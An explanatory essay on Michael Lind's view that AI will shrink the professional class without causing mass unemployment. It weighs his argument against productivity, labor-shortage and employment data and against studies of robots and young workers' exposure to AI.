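# Michael Lind's argument that mass job loss to AI and robots is overstated

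## What Lind argues and which forecasts he rejects

Michael Lind (born 1962) is an American writer who teaches public affairs at the University of Texas at Austin. He expects artificial intelligence (AI) to eliminate many professional jobs, but he doubts that it will leave most people without work. The public is more worried. Ezra Klein's May 2026 New York Times column, *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, cites a March Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

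Lind comes to the subject from economic history and the study of class. *Land of Promise* (2012) is his economic history of the United States. In *Big Is Beautiful* (2018), he and the policy analyst Robert D. Atkinson try to debunk what their subtitle calls the myth of small business. *The New Class War* (2020) describes a conflict between a university-trained managerial elite, which runs large companies, government agencies and nonprofits, and a working class that has lost most of its unions, churches and local party organizations. According to a review in the magazine Commonweal, Lind argues in *Hell to Pay* (2023) that many Americans are badly paid because they have so little leverage over their employers.

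### Terms

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. A task is smaller than a job. For example, software that adds up columns of figures does part of a bookkeeper's work but may not affect the rest.

Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the phrase in 1930, according to *Automation Anxiety* in The Wilson Quarterly. A wave of layoffs does not count as technological unemployment if the people laid off soon find other work.

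Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, treats it as the economic statistic that reflects technology most directly. If a country produces the same output as last year with 10% fewer hours of work, its labor productivity rises by about 11% (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). If machines were replacing workers on a large scale and output didn't fall, labor productivity should rise quickly.

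Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital (machines, buildings, software) explains. Economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labor's share of income × growth in hours)

If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital receives a third of income, total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. Labor productivity grows faster, by about 2%, because workers have more equipment per hour. Total factor productivity is often read as a measure of technical progress, but it also includes measurement errors.

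### Lind's writing on wages, power and AI

In the 1990s, long before the current AI boom, Lind suggested that rising American productivity might not be enough to raise wages given outsourcing and foreign competition. The economist Paul Krugman called him ignorant for it. The Washington Examiner's *Michael Lind's class war* recounts the dispute and concludes in Lind's favor. Lind still believes that workers do not automatically share in productivity gains.

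*The New Class War* applied this argument to basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, which people who expect mass unemployment often propose. The Washington Examiner's review reports that Lind considers such a payment insufficient or even counterproductive. His reason is partly political. In the January 2020 interview *Michael Lind on Reviving Democracy* in The American Interest, he defined republicanism as the idea that "ordinary people should have power", which excludes an autocracy whose rulers compensate everyone else.

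In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lind still wrote mainly about pay. Besides *Hell to Pay*, he published the essay "Libertarians' Big Lie on Wages" in Compact on May 9. Free-market economists replied, including in Econlib's *Michael Lind’s Attack on Libertarians*, which called his language about wages misleading. In an undated Spectator essay, *Why bad jobs are the root of America’s problems*, Lind attributes the spread of low-wage jobs to "the collapse of worker power".

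By 2026 Lind was writing directly about AI and employment. His essay *The lie of the white-collar job*, published in the online magazine UnHerd on February 28, predicts heavy job losses among lawyers, doctors, professors and managers, and much lighter losses among people without degrees (Lind, 2026). He discussed the consequences in more depth that year in *Why Britain And America Keep Betraying Their Working Class*, an interview on the podcast Thinking Class. He still explained low wages as he had in 2023, but his focus had shifted from badly paid workers to well-paid ones.

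Another UnHerd essay from late September 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), is about regulation rather than jobs. Lind argues that AI is a set of tools with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, and that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with its dangers.

### The forecasts

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who says, in Klein's account, that up to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within the next five years. Klein quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, as expecting most white-collar work to "be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", a forecast that should be testable by the end of 2027. OpenAI has published a policy paper calling for a 32-hour week, so that AI produces mass leisure rather than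 mass joblessness.

Amodei's figure is an upper limit and covers only junior office jobs, while Suleyman's statement covers office work at every level. In Klein's account, neither man predicts that most of the workforce will be unemployed, since many people do manual or care work.

Lind names none of these forecasters in the February essay, but his view of office work is closer to theirs than his reputation as a doubter might suggest. He writes that AI "may well wipe out whole chunks of the upper middle class". In the Thinking Class interview he said that the jobs of paralegals and junior lawyers, who spend much of their time looking up cases, are "not long for this world". He could accept Amodei's number in full and still hold his position. He rejects the inference from such losses to a general loss of work, and the belief that people must then choose between a well-paid job and what he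 calls "a universal dole".

### The argument step by step

The February essay moves between economics, memoir and social satire, but its reasoning can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. The United States has two middle classes. Members of the upper one have professional jobs that require a degree, live in expensive houses and pay other people to look after their children and parents. Members of the lower one need a high-school education or some further training, use their homes to earn or save money, and rely mainly on relatives for care.
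2. AI replaces intellectual work done at a desk first, and most of that work belongs to the upper middle class. Robots able to replace nurses, police officers and mechanics will take longer.
3. The upper middle class had grown too large before AI arrived, so it would shrink in any case.
4. Lower-middle-class households often combine wages with side businesses, rent and government benefits, and new technology can add to some of these incomes.
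5. If job losses spread much further, governments can raise existing benefits in steps.

Conclusion: AI will speed up the decline of an oversized professional class, but most households will still be able to make a living.

Lind's argument about employment depends almost entirely on his premise about robots. His points about household income and benefits concern how people would cope if jobs disappeared, and someone who expects mass unemployment could agree with both. Yet Lind offers little support for the claim about robots. He writes that it will be "some time" before they can do such jobs, but he gives no date and doesn't discuss the state of robotics. He also told Thinking Class that factories returning to the United States will be largely automated, so by his own account not all physical work is protected. The protected jobs are those in homes, hospitals and streets, where conditions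 vary more than on a production line.

Lind offers the most evidence for his claim that the professional class is too large. The share of Americans with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 7.7% in 1960 to 16.2% in 1980 and 38.7% in 2024, while only 19.3% of job postings in 2025 required one. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that a year after finishing, 52% of graduates work in jobs that do not need their degree, and 45% still do after ten years. The comparison with job postings is weaker than it looks because postings count vacancies, and high-turnover jobs, such as shop and restaurant work, produce vacancies far more often than jobs people keep for decades. The St. Louis figures do not have this problem. They suggest that many graduates were underemployed for reasons unrelated to AI, but they do not show how many of the remaining professional jobs AI will replace.

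Lind imagines household enterprises such as selling home-baked goods online, making furniture with 3-D printers or renting out a room. He acknowledges that local zoning rules forbid much of this. He wants those rules loosened and expects property owners in wealthy neighborhoods to resist. His hopes for home businesses are somewhat ironic coming from the co-author of *Big Is Beautiful*, though he does not promise that such businesses will make anyone rich. In the interview he described a future "mediocre majority" of self-employed people and employees of very small firms.

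### Which claims Lind makes

Skeptics about mass job loss tend to treat three separate claims as one: that automation is not accelerating now, that it did not cause past wage stagnation, and that it will not cause mass unemployment. Each could be true while the others are false, and Lind is not equally committed to all three.

In the February essay, Lind thinks AI may hasten the decline of professional work. He raises the possibility that AI progress is exaggerated only to say that there would be too few affluent young professionals even then. He does not argue that automation has failed to speed up. Economists who study productivity make that argument, and the data have become harder to interpret. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth in American labor productivity at 2.4% a year since 2022, against about 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, and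 considers it too early to credit AI.

Lind is much firmer about past wages. He writes that business leaders were pretending when they blamed stagnant pay on workers' lack of education and skills. He blames the offshoring of industry, immigration and the near-disappearance of private-sector unions. Automation appears on neither list, so he does not argue against it directly. But the skills explanation usually rests on the claim that computers raised the demand for educated workers and left the others behind, so rejecting it means rejecting much of the case for blaming technology. The Economic Policy Institute rejects that case explicitly, saying that research blaming computers for the rise in wage inequality "has not stood the test of time". Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, disagrees in City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market?*, where he calls falling demand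 for labor because of technology one of the defining trends of the last 40 years.

Lind thinks mass unemployment is unlikely but does not rule it out. He writes that AI's destruction of jobs is "not the sweeping problem we think it is", but he also calls it "conceivable" that sufficiently advanced technology could bring widespread unemployment or lower wages in most occupations. This makes his position more defensible but harder to test, because he gives no level of unemployment or date that would prove him wrong.

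Other people who doubt mass job loss cite productivity figures, labor shortages and the history of failed automation scares. Lind's February essay does not rely on this evidence, though the evidence may support his conclusion.

### Where the disagreement lies

One difficulty is that the two middle classes trade with each other. Lawyers and managers who lose their salaries will hire fewer cleaners, builders and nannies. Some will also look for the jobs Lind regards as safe, which would tend to push down pay there. The February essay does not address this, but Lind gave part of an answer in the interview. He expects governments, probably local and regional ones in many cases, to fund more jobs in health care, child care and elder care, because most people will not earn enough to buy these services themselves. The money would have to come from taxes on the owners of capital.

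The future Lind describes still has work in it, but it is hardly comfortable. He compared the productive enterprise of the future to a Texas oil well, a very expensive piece of equipment with a small crew. Its owners would be stronger because they would no longer depend on thousands of employees. Employment could hold up in such an economy while workers lost most of their remaining leverage, and *Hell to Pay* blames low wages on that kind of loss. A forecaster who counts jobs and one who worries about income and power could therefore disagree about whether the warnings had come true.

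Klein also thinks mass unemployment is unlikely, but he doubts that smaller job losses would be easier to handle. He suggests that AI displacing 8 million workers might be harder to deal with than AI displacing 80 million, because the larger disaster would force the government to act, as the Covid pandemic did. After competition from China eliminated about 2 million US jobs, the affected towns got very little help. Lind finds it reassuring that job losses would be confined to one class, and says he will not lament that class shrinking. By Klein's reasoning, members of that class could expect a few months of unemployment insurance and some ineffective retraining.

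## Productivity growth as evidence against accelerating automation

People who doubt that machines will soon take most jobs often point to productivity. They argue that if automation were speeding up, output per hour of work would be rising fast, but it rose slowly for much of the past two decades. The argument comes mainly from economists and think tanks.

Lind usually discusses productivity in connection with wages. In a 2020 interview with The American Interest, he said that because of automation and productivity growth, most new working-class jobs were in hospitality, health care and retail, where pay is poor and unions are rare. In this account, automation moves people into worse jobs but does not leave them without work. J. D. Vance, who became US vice president in 2025, emphasized a different point from Lind's *The New Class War* in *A Class War for Our Time* (American Greatness, 2020).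 He summarized the book as saying that Western elites invested in cheap foreign labor instead of raising productivity at home. On that view, slow productivity growth is a reason to criticize American employers rather than a reason for their workers to feel secure.

### The inference

Robert Atkinson, later Lind's co-author, joined this debate when US unemployment was still above 7%. Miller and Atkinson (2013), in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, rejected the popular explanation that computerized machines had raised productivity so much that workers were no longer needed. Later events supported their view. By early 2019 the Federal Reserve had spent two years raising interest rates, partly out of concern that the economy was creating too many jobs.

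In CEPR's *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* (2019), the economist Dean Baker wrote that replacing labor with technology is what economists call productivity growth, whether the technology is a tractor or a robot. Productivity had grown by less than 1.3% a year since 2006, so he saw no evidence of mass displacement. *A Guide to Labor Supply*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, applied the same test to 2022. Employers were complaining of labor shortages that year and had a strong incentive to automate, yet productivity fell for four quarters in a row.

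MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where Are the Robots?* uses productivity growth to test fears about robots, but accepts that technology replaced millions of jobs between 1990 and 2010. That period includes the boom of 1995 to 2005, when productivity grew by almost 3% a year. Because productivity growth rose during a known wave of automation, low growth is stronger evidence that automation is not accelerating.

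### Hours, output and productivity

Since labor productivity is output per hour, hours worked must equal output divided by labor productivity. If output grows by a rate *y* and productivity by a rate *p*, hours change by a factor of (1 + *y*) / (1 + *p*). For small changes this is roughly:

growth in hours ≈ growth in output − growth in labor productivity

Suppose output grows by 2% a year and machines halve the total hours worked within ten years. Hours must then fall by about 6.7% a year, to 0.933 of the previous year's level, so productivity must grow by 1.02 / 0.933 − 1, or about 9.3% a year. (The approximate formula gives 8.7%, slightly too low because it is accurate only for small changes.) By the end of the decade, an hour of work would produce 2.4 times as much as at the start.

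In a milder case, hours fall 10% over five years. Each year's hours are then 0.979 times the previous year's, and productivity must grow by 1.02 / 0.979 − 1, or about 4.2% a year.

The formula is true by definition, but the assumption about output may not hold, because hours can also fall when businesses produce less. American manufacturing hours have recently fallen both from lower output and from higher productivity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In 2024 factory hours fell by 1.2%, mostly because output dropped by 0.9%, while productivity rose by only 0.3%. In 2025 hours fell by a further 0.9% even though output grew by 1.0%, because productivity rose by 1.8%. City Journal attributes blue-collar job losses mainly to slower output growth and the policies behind it, not to faster automation.

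Slow productivity growth is therefore evidence against one kind of job loss, in which machines do the work and the economy produces as much as before. It does not rule out a slump, and it is weak evidence about losses confined to a small part of the workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that entry-level office jobs account for 6% of all hours, that half of them disappear within five years, and that nobody who loses one finds other work. Total hours would fall by 3%. With output growing by 2% a year, productivity would need to grow by only about 2.6% a year, which the United States has exceeded before. Dario Amodei's upper estimate for junior office jobs could come true without an extraordinary productivity boom, and so could the white-collar losses that Lind predicts.

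### The American figures

The table compares these thresholds with US growth rates. The 1947–73 figure comes from a column in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper. Estimates for the 2010s vary with the years chosen and later revisions, but all are low.

| Period or scenario | Growth in labor productivity per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.8% | Sun Journal |
| 1995–2005 | just under 3% | CEPR |
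| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2008–15 | 1.2% | Sun Journal |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2024 | 3.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 2.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Needed to cut hours by 10% in five years | 4.2% | calculated above |
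| Needed to halve hours in ten years | 9.3% | calculated above |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since Lind published *The New Class War* in January 2020, and skeptics can no longer call it unusually slow, because it has returned to its post-1947 average of 2.2%. It has not picked up further since his essay of February 2026. Total hours worked are still rising, but they grew by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output grew by 2.3%. If output grew by 2% a year and productivity by 3.2%, its 2024 rate, total hours would take almost 60 years to halve.

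It is unclear how much of the recovery is due to AI. In *Q1 2026*, the economist Martin Fleming (2026) estimated in May that the underlying trend in productivity growth had risen to 2.5% a year, from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. He thinks that AI "could be contributing", mainly in the technology sector. By 2025, half of the technology firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had built AI deeply into their business processes, compared with fewer than 6% of the other firms in the index. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology, believes that AI caused a productivity boom in 2025, while Baker doubts that there will be an AI boom.

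The timing counts against AI as the main cause of the recent productivity growth. In October 2025, 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 6% a year earlier. That earlier figure came near the end of 2024, the strongest recent year for productivity growth, which then slowed in 2025 as more firms adopted AI. However, these figures are shares of firms, and a few very large users could affect productivity more than thousands of small ones.

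Some of the improvement may also reflect an error in counting hours. The payroll survey behind the official figures includes many unauthorized immigrants, but the state unemployment insurance records that statisticians use to correct it leave them out. If this omission grew in 2024 and 2025, as Fleming considers possible, measured hours would grow too slowly and measured productivity too quickly. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests, however, that weak hiring may be holding productivity back.

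### Late gains and the productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics may be slow to reflect the effects of a new technology. Brynjolfsson and his fellow economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve". A company that adopts a major technology must first redesign its processes, retrain its staff and build new software. This work takes many hours, but official statistics count little of what it creates as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stalls at first, then rises when the investment starts to increase output.

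A hypothetical company has 100 people who produce 100 units a day. When it assigns ten of them to reorganize the business around AI, output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are doing useful work. Two years later, 80 people can produce 100 units, and output per hour is 25% above its original level.

The introduction to the *'tech economics' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website gives a similar reason for delay. Companies are built around human workers, so they must rethink their whole organization before they can exploit a technology fully. The introduction adds that a crisis can bring abrupt adoption of existing technologies, which would make the later part of the curve steep.

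The J-curve weakens the productivity argument as a forecast, but not as a description of the present. In the example, all 100 people still have jobs during the dip, and the company needs fewer of them only once measured productivity has risen. A country at the bottom of the curve may have a great deal of displacement ahead, but that displacement has not yet happened.

### So-so automation

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call it "so-so automation" when machines are just good enough to replace workers but not much better or cheaper. For example, a supermarket may replace a cashier who costs $20 an hour with a self-checkout machine that costs $19. The cashier loses the job, and the supermarket saves 5% on that task. Prices barely fall, so customers have little extra to spend, and the change creates few new jobs elsewhere.

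This objection is strongest against arguments that rely on total factor productivity. Noahpinion's *American workers need lots and lots of robots* argues that mass automation should produce a boom like the one that followed the mechanization of farming, and finds no such boom in total factor productivity growth. But so-so automation adds almost nothing to that measure, because it replaces an expensive worker with an expensive machine, so the labor market could change a great deal while total factor productivity hardly changes.

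Replacing workers with machines can raise output per hour even when it saves little money. If a shop with 100 employees replaces ten of them with machines and sells as much as before, its output per hour rises by 11%. If the ten stay unemployed, national output per hour rises too, though the hours other people spend building and maintaining the machines reduce the gain. The national figure stays flat only if total output falls or if the ten find less productive work, such as delivering meals. So-so automation together with slow productivity growth therefore suggests that people have moved into worse jobs, which is close to what Lind described in 2020.

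Automation can do serious harm without causing mass unemployment. According to a summary of Acemoglu (2026) in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, digital technology has increased inequality and polarized the labor market over the past 40 years. Acemoglu wants to steer AI away from "excessive automation" and toward tools that help workers.

### Why past growth does not limit future growth

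Past productivity growth cannot show what a much more capable technology will do. Baker conceded this in a 2019 article. He cited forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office and the Social Security trustees that implied growth of 1.8% to 1.9% a year, but admitted that forecasters had missed both the upturn of 1995 and the slowdown of 2006. They seem to have been wrong again, as growth since late 2019 has been 2.2%.

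That error is small compared with the changes that mass job loss would require. Even the 10% cut in hours would require productivity to grow almost twice as fast as it has since 2019, and about 1.5 times as fast as in the postwar decades. AI may bring this about, and the data do not rule it out. The figures could show it happening, but only after a delay, because single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4% and later raised the estimate to 2.1%. Its preliminary figure for the third quarter is 3.6%, with a revision due on December 8. Two or three years of growth above 4% with falling hours would be strong evidence of accelerating automation, but a few strong quarters would not.

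### Fast growth without mass unemployment

Even a productivity boom would not have to cause mass unemployment. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, answers Bill Gates and Elon Musk with the example of 1947 to 1973, when American productivity grew by roughly 3% a year. Wages and living standards rose quickly for most people, and unemployment was below 4% in 1968. Total hours rose in those decades because output grew faster than productivity.

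Productivity growth can itself raise output, because when each hour of work yields more, companies can cut prices or raise wages, and people can buy more. Baker's earlier article adds that faster productivity growth holds down inflation, so the Federal Reserve can keep interest rates lower and let spending grow. The worked example's assumption of 2% output growth is therefore probably too low for a real productivity boom. But demand may not keep up, particularly if most of the gains go to people who save them.

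If demand did fall behind, Baker would shorten working hours. A 10% fall in total hours would eliminate no jobs if the standard week went from 40 hours to 36. Halving total hours without cutting jobs would mean a 20-hour week. In that scenario an hour of work yields 2.4 times as much as before, so each person would produce about 22% more in 20 hours than they had in 40. They could work half as long for higher weekly pay if wages kept pace with productivity.

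The Economic Policy Institute finds that wages have lagged behind productivity since 1979, even though productivity growth has been slower in that period. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.1%. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Baker blames law and policy. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with about 6% now. He calculates that the federal minimum wage would be nearly $28 an hour, not $7.25, if it had continued to rise with productivity after 1968.

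ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) is more optimistic. The think tank, which also published Miller and Atkinson's report, wants machines to take over more of the manual, clerical and service work that people find unsatisfying, so that workers can move to better jobs. Lind's account of the past gives some reason to doubt this, since the workers he described in 2020 had moved to worse jobs. He attributes low pay to workers' loss of power, which is much closer to Baker's explanation. In WhoWhatWhy's interview *Wage Suppression and the Fate of the Republic*, Lind's remedies for the gap between wages and productivity are limits on offshoring, higher union membership and more collective bargaining.

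## Labor shortages and employment data

Employment figures are more direct evidence about jobs than productivity growth is. People who doubt forecasts of mass job loss often point to low unemployment and to employers who say they cannot find enough workers. They argue that employers would not face shortages if machines were making workers unnecessary.

Lind makes little use of labor shortages in his essays on work, and most of the employment figures he cites describe a surplus of graduates. In his Spectator essay, he cites a Federal Reserve finding that 41% of recent graduates in 2020 were in jobs that did not require a degree. That was two years before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have caused it. He also cites a 2021 study by Burning Glass, a labor-market research company, of the four in ten graduates who start out underemployed. Two-thirds of them were still underemployed after five years,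 and three-quarters of that group were still underemployed after ten. That comes to 20% of all graduates, well below the 45% in his February 2026 essay, though the 20% omits people who fell out of graduate jobs later.

Unfilled vacancies for nurses, caregivers or mechanics would support Lind's view that robots will not replace them soon, but his February essay cites none.

### The current American figures

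US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest rate since January 2025.

Economists disagree about whether the fall in unemployment is good news. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, says unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because people left the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. He quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs.

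The 1 million figure is probably a statistical error. Each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months, which can create a false jump or drop. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, uses an experimental series that removes this distortion and finds that the labor force grew by 337,000, compared with more than 1 million the year before. Because the labor force grew so slowly, average job growth of 58,000 a month over the past six months was enough to bring unemployment down.

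People who give up looking for work are not counted in the unemployment rate, but they still lower the employment rate. Berger reports that the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54, whom economists call prime-age workers, was 80.70% in November, unchanged from October. So there is no sign that the unemployment rate is missing a general loss of jobs because people have stopped looking for work. However, the prime-age rate leaves out everyone under 25, and therefore most recent graduates.

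Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). That is about 1.1 openings for each of the 6.9 million people who were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) found another 5.7 million people in August who wanted a job but were not actively looking or could not start one. Including them lowers the ratio to about 0.6 openings per person.

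Few workers are changing jobs. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that in October employers hired at a rate of 3.4% and laid off 1% of workers, close to a record low, while 2.1% quit. Low turnover is much better for people who already have jobs than for people looking for their first one. Openings have fallen from 7.5% of jobs in March 2022 to 4.6%, although that is still the highest rate since May 2024.

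In the latest rise in job openings, finance and insurance added 162,000 and professional and business services added 108,000, together more than the economy's net increase of 214,000. Irwin notes that these fields seem among the most vulnerable to AI. However, the figures cover only one month of advertised jobs, and the hiring rate did not change.

November's job changes also don't fit neatly with Lind's division between desk work and physical work. Health care added 17,000 jobs and construction 8,000, as he might expect, but leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, even though robots can't yet replace a hotel's staff.

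### What a shortage can show

A labor shortage exists when employers cannot fill jobs at the wages they offer. The wage matters because an employer who offers too little will be short of workers in almost any economy. An American Compass article jokes that "labor shortage" is libertarian for "more than titans of industry want to spend."

Shortages have several possible causes, and most of them reveal little about automation.

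| Cause | Likely signs | What it suggests about automation |
|---|---|---|
| Aging population | More people retire than start work; pay rises | Machines have not fully replaced the missing workers |
| Low pay | High turnover; pay stays flat | Very little, since higher pay might fill the jobs |
| Economic boom | Openings rise in most industries, then fall in a slump | Little about the long run |
| Scarce skills | Pay rises in one occupation while others have too many applicants | Demand may be falling in those other occupations |

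Truck driving in 2021 looks like a case of real scarcity. Noahpinion recalls that drivers' wages soared that year, even though a colleague had insisted that the job would soon be obsolete. There is no such sign across the economy now. Hourly wages rose by 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so pay bought roughly 0.7% less than a year earlier. (The 1.0% gain in the productivity statistics also counts benefits and covers a slightly earlier period.)

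City Journal's *Bring on the bots* predicts a lasting labor shortage because Americans are having fewer children and many adults do not seem to want a job. If so, low unemployment will become a poor indicator of how many jobs automation has eliminated. Suppose a country has 100 workers and 96 jobs, so unemployment is 4%. If four workers retire and machines eliminate four jobs, 96 workers and 92 jobs remain, and unemployment is 4.2%. Automation has eliminated about 4% of all jobs, but the unemployment rate has barely changed. This would not be technological unemployment, however, because almost nobody who wants work has lost it.

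Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, complains that economists blame technology for workers' troubles and then, in the same lecture, blame labor shortages for holding back growth. He sees a contradiction, since lower demand for workers should make them easier to find. This is a good objection to anyone who makes both claims about the economy as a whole, but it is weaker when the claims concern different occupations. A hospital can be short of night nurses in the same city where a bank has stopped hiring junior programmers, and the programmers cannot become nurses without years of training.

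Cass's examples come from industries that have automated little. Productivity in construction has been falling for 50 years, and health care is short of everyone from doctors to home health aides. Farmers brought in more than 300,000 seasonal workers on H-2A visas in 2023, compared with fewer than 50,000 in 2005. These shortages are good evidence that machines have not taken over building sites, hospitals and farms, but they offer almost no evidence about offices, where AI is spreading first. Cass points out that employment in law, finance and programming grew quickly as computers made those workers more productive, but he leaves open whether AI will reverse that growth.

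### Shortages and Lind's explanation of low pay

Lind has a reason to distrust employers who complain of shortages, because he blames low pay on workers' loss of bargaining power. In the Spectator essay, he also accuses medium and large firms of informally agreeing on "salary bands", a form of wage-fixing that he says is illegal but tolerated. He objects to the phrase "left behind" because it implies that plenty of good jobs are waiting for people who move or get more education. Employers who say they get no qualified applicants are making much the same excuse as the business leaders who, in Lind's view, pretended that a lack of skills kept wages down.

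Labor shortages can persist even when workers have little bargaining power, because an employer with power over wages may prefer to leave a job vacant rather than raise pay. When employers compete for scarce workers, pay should instead rise until they fill the jobs or stop trying.

Suppose a nursing home pays ten aides $15 an hour. If it must offer $16 to attract an eleventh, it also has to raise everyone else's pay to match. Hiring the new aide therefore costs $16 in wages plus an extra dollar for each of the other ten, or $26 an hour. If an aide's work brings in $20 an hour, the home would hire someone at $15 but will not raise its offer. The vacancy remains, and the manager complains of a labor shortage. Economists call this kind of power over wages monopsony.

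Lind could therefore cite shortages without contradicting himself, but only as evidence that the nursing home still wants a human being to do the work. The vacancy does not mean that aides are in a strong position, and on Lind's view, a government that answered the complaint by admitting more foreign workers would make their position worse. His list of jobs that robots cannot yet do also overlaps with his list of bad jobs. Caregivers are on the February list, and the Spectator essay names low-end nursing care, along with retail, fast food and cleaning, as work in which people fear being trapped.

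### Occupational churn

Occupational churn is the rate at which some occupations shrink and others grow. It can capture disruption that doesn't show up in total employment. For example, if an economy of 100 jobs loses six typists and gains six nurses, total employment stays the same despite 12 jobs' worth of change.

In *False Alarmism* (2017), Robert Atkinson and John Wu used census records to measure occupational churn in the United States from 1850 to 2015. The Patriot Post's *Embrace the Robots* (2017) reports their main finding, that churn in recent decades was the lowest of the period. They put churn after 2000 at 38% of its 1950–2000 level. Earlier changes were far larger. Railroad occupations grew by 600% in the 1850s and began to shrink in the 1920s as cars and trucks took over. More than 100,000 people operated elevators in 1950, and within a few decades the occupation had nearly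 disappeared. The number of telephone operators and data-entry clerks has halved since 2000, but there have been too few such declines to match the past.

This was strong evidence against the claim, common at the time, that robots were already transforming the labor market, but it is now old. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers came to a similar conclusion about 1990 to 2017, but they also found that change had accelerated since 2019. Churn also doesn't measure changes within an occupation. If companies stopped hiring 23-year-old programmers and kept more 45-year-old ones, the number of programmers might not change.

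### Industrial robots and local jobs

The best-known evidence that machines do reduce employment comes from factories. In *Robots and Jobs*, which first appeared in 2017, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Because a local boom or slump can affect both robot purchases and jobs, they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe.

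"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In an area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, 60 more robots would mean 200 fewer people in work, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The national effect was small because the United States had few robots.

Later studies disagree about the total effect. Noahpinion concludes from the research that automation so far "seems to be complementing humans more than replacing them." *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10%, while non-adopters lost jobs. The adopters may have grown by taking customers from their rivals, so this finding does not show that robots increased total employment.

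The German evidence is a better comparison because it also covers whole local economies. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues (2021) found that German factories cut jobs too, but new jobs in services fully offset the losses. The dispute is mainly about whether other employers hire the workers factories no longer need. In a newspaper interview quoted in Infonomena's *Robots and Good Jobs on the Other Side of Covid-flation*, Acemoglu himself expects factory automation to create a surplus of workers and push down wages unless other industries absorb them.

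Total employment in Germany held up, but young people entering the labor force bore most of the burden of the change. Factories mostly kept their existing workers, often in new tasks, and offered fewer jobs to newcomers.

### Young workers and AI

Something similar may now be happening in offices. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up.

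Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations, allowing for changes that affected a whole company, such as a fall in sales. The gap at that time was 13%. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline, and the losses were greatest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

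A gap of 19% measures employment in exposed jobs relative to employment elsewhere, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment elsewhere rose from 100 to 111 (90 / 111 ≈ 0.81). Some of the missing workers may never have been hired, and some may be working in other occupations.

Even a gap of this size would barely change the national unemployment rate. As an illustration, if 3 million young people would normally work in the most exposed jobs and 19% of those positions were missing, the shortfall would be 570,000 jobs. In a labor force of about 171 million, that would add 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate if everyone affected were still looking for work.

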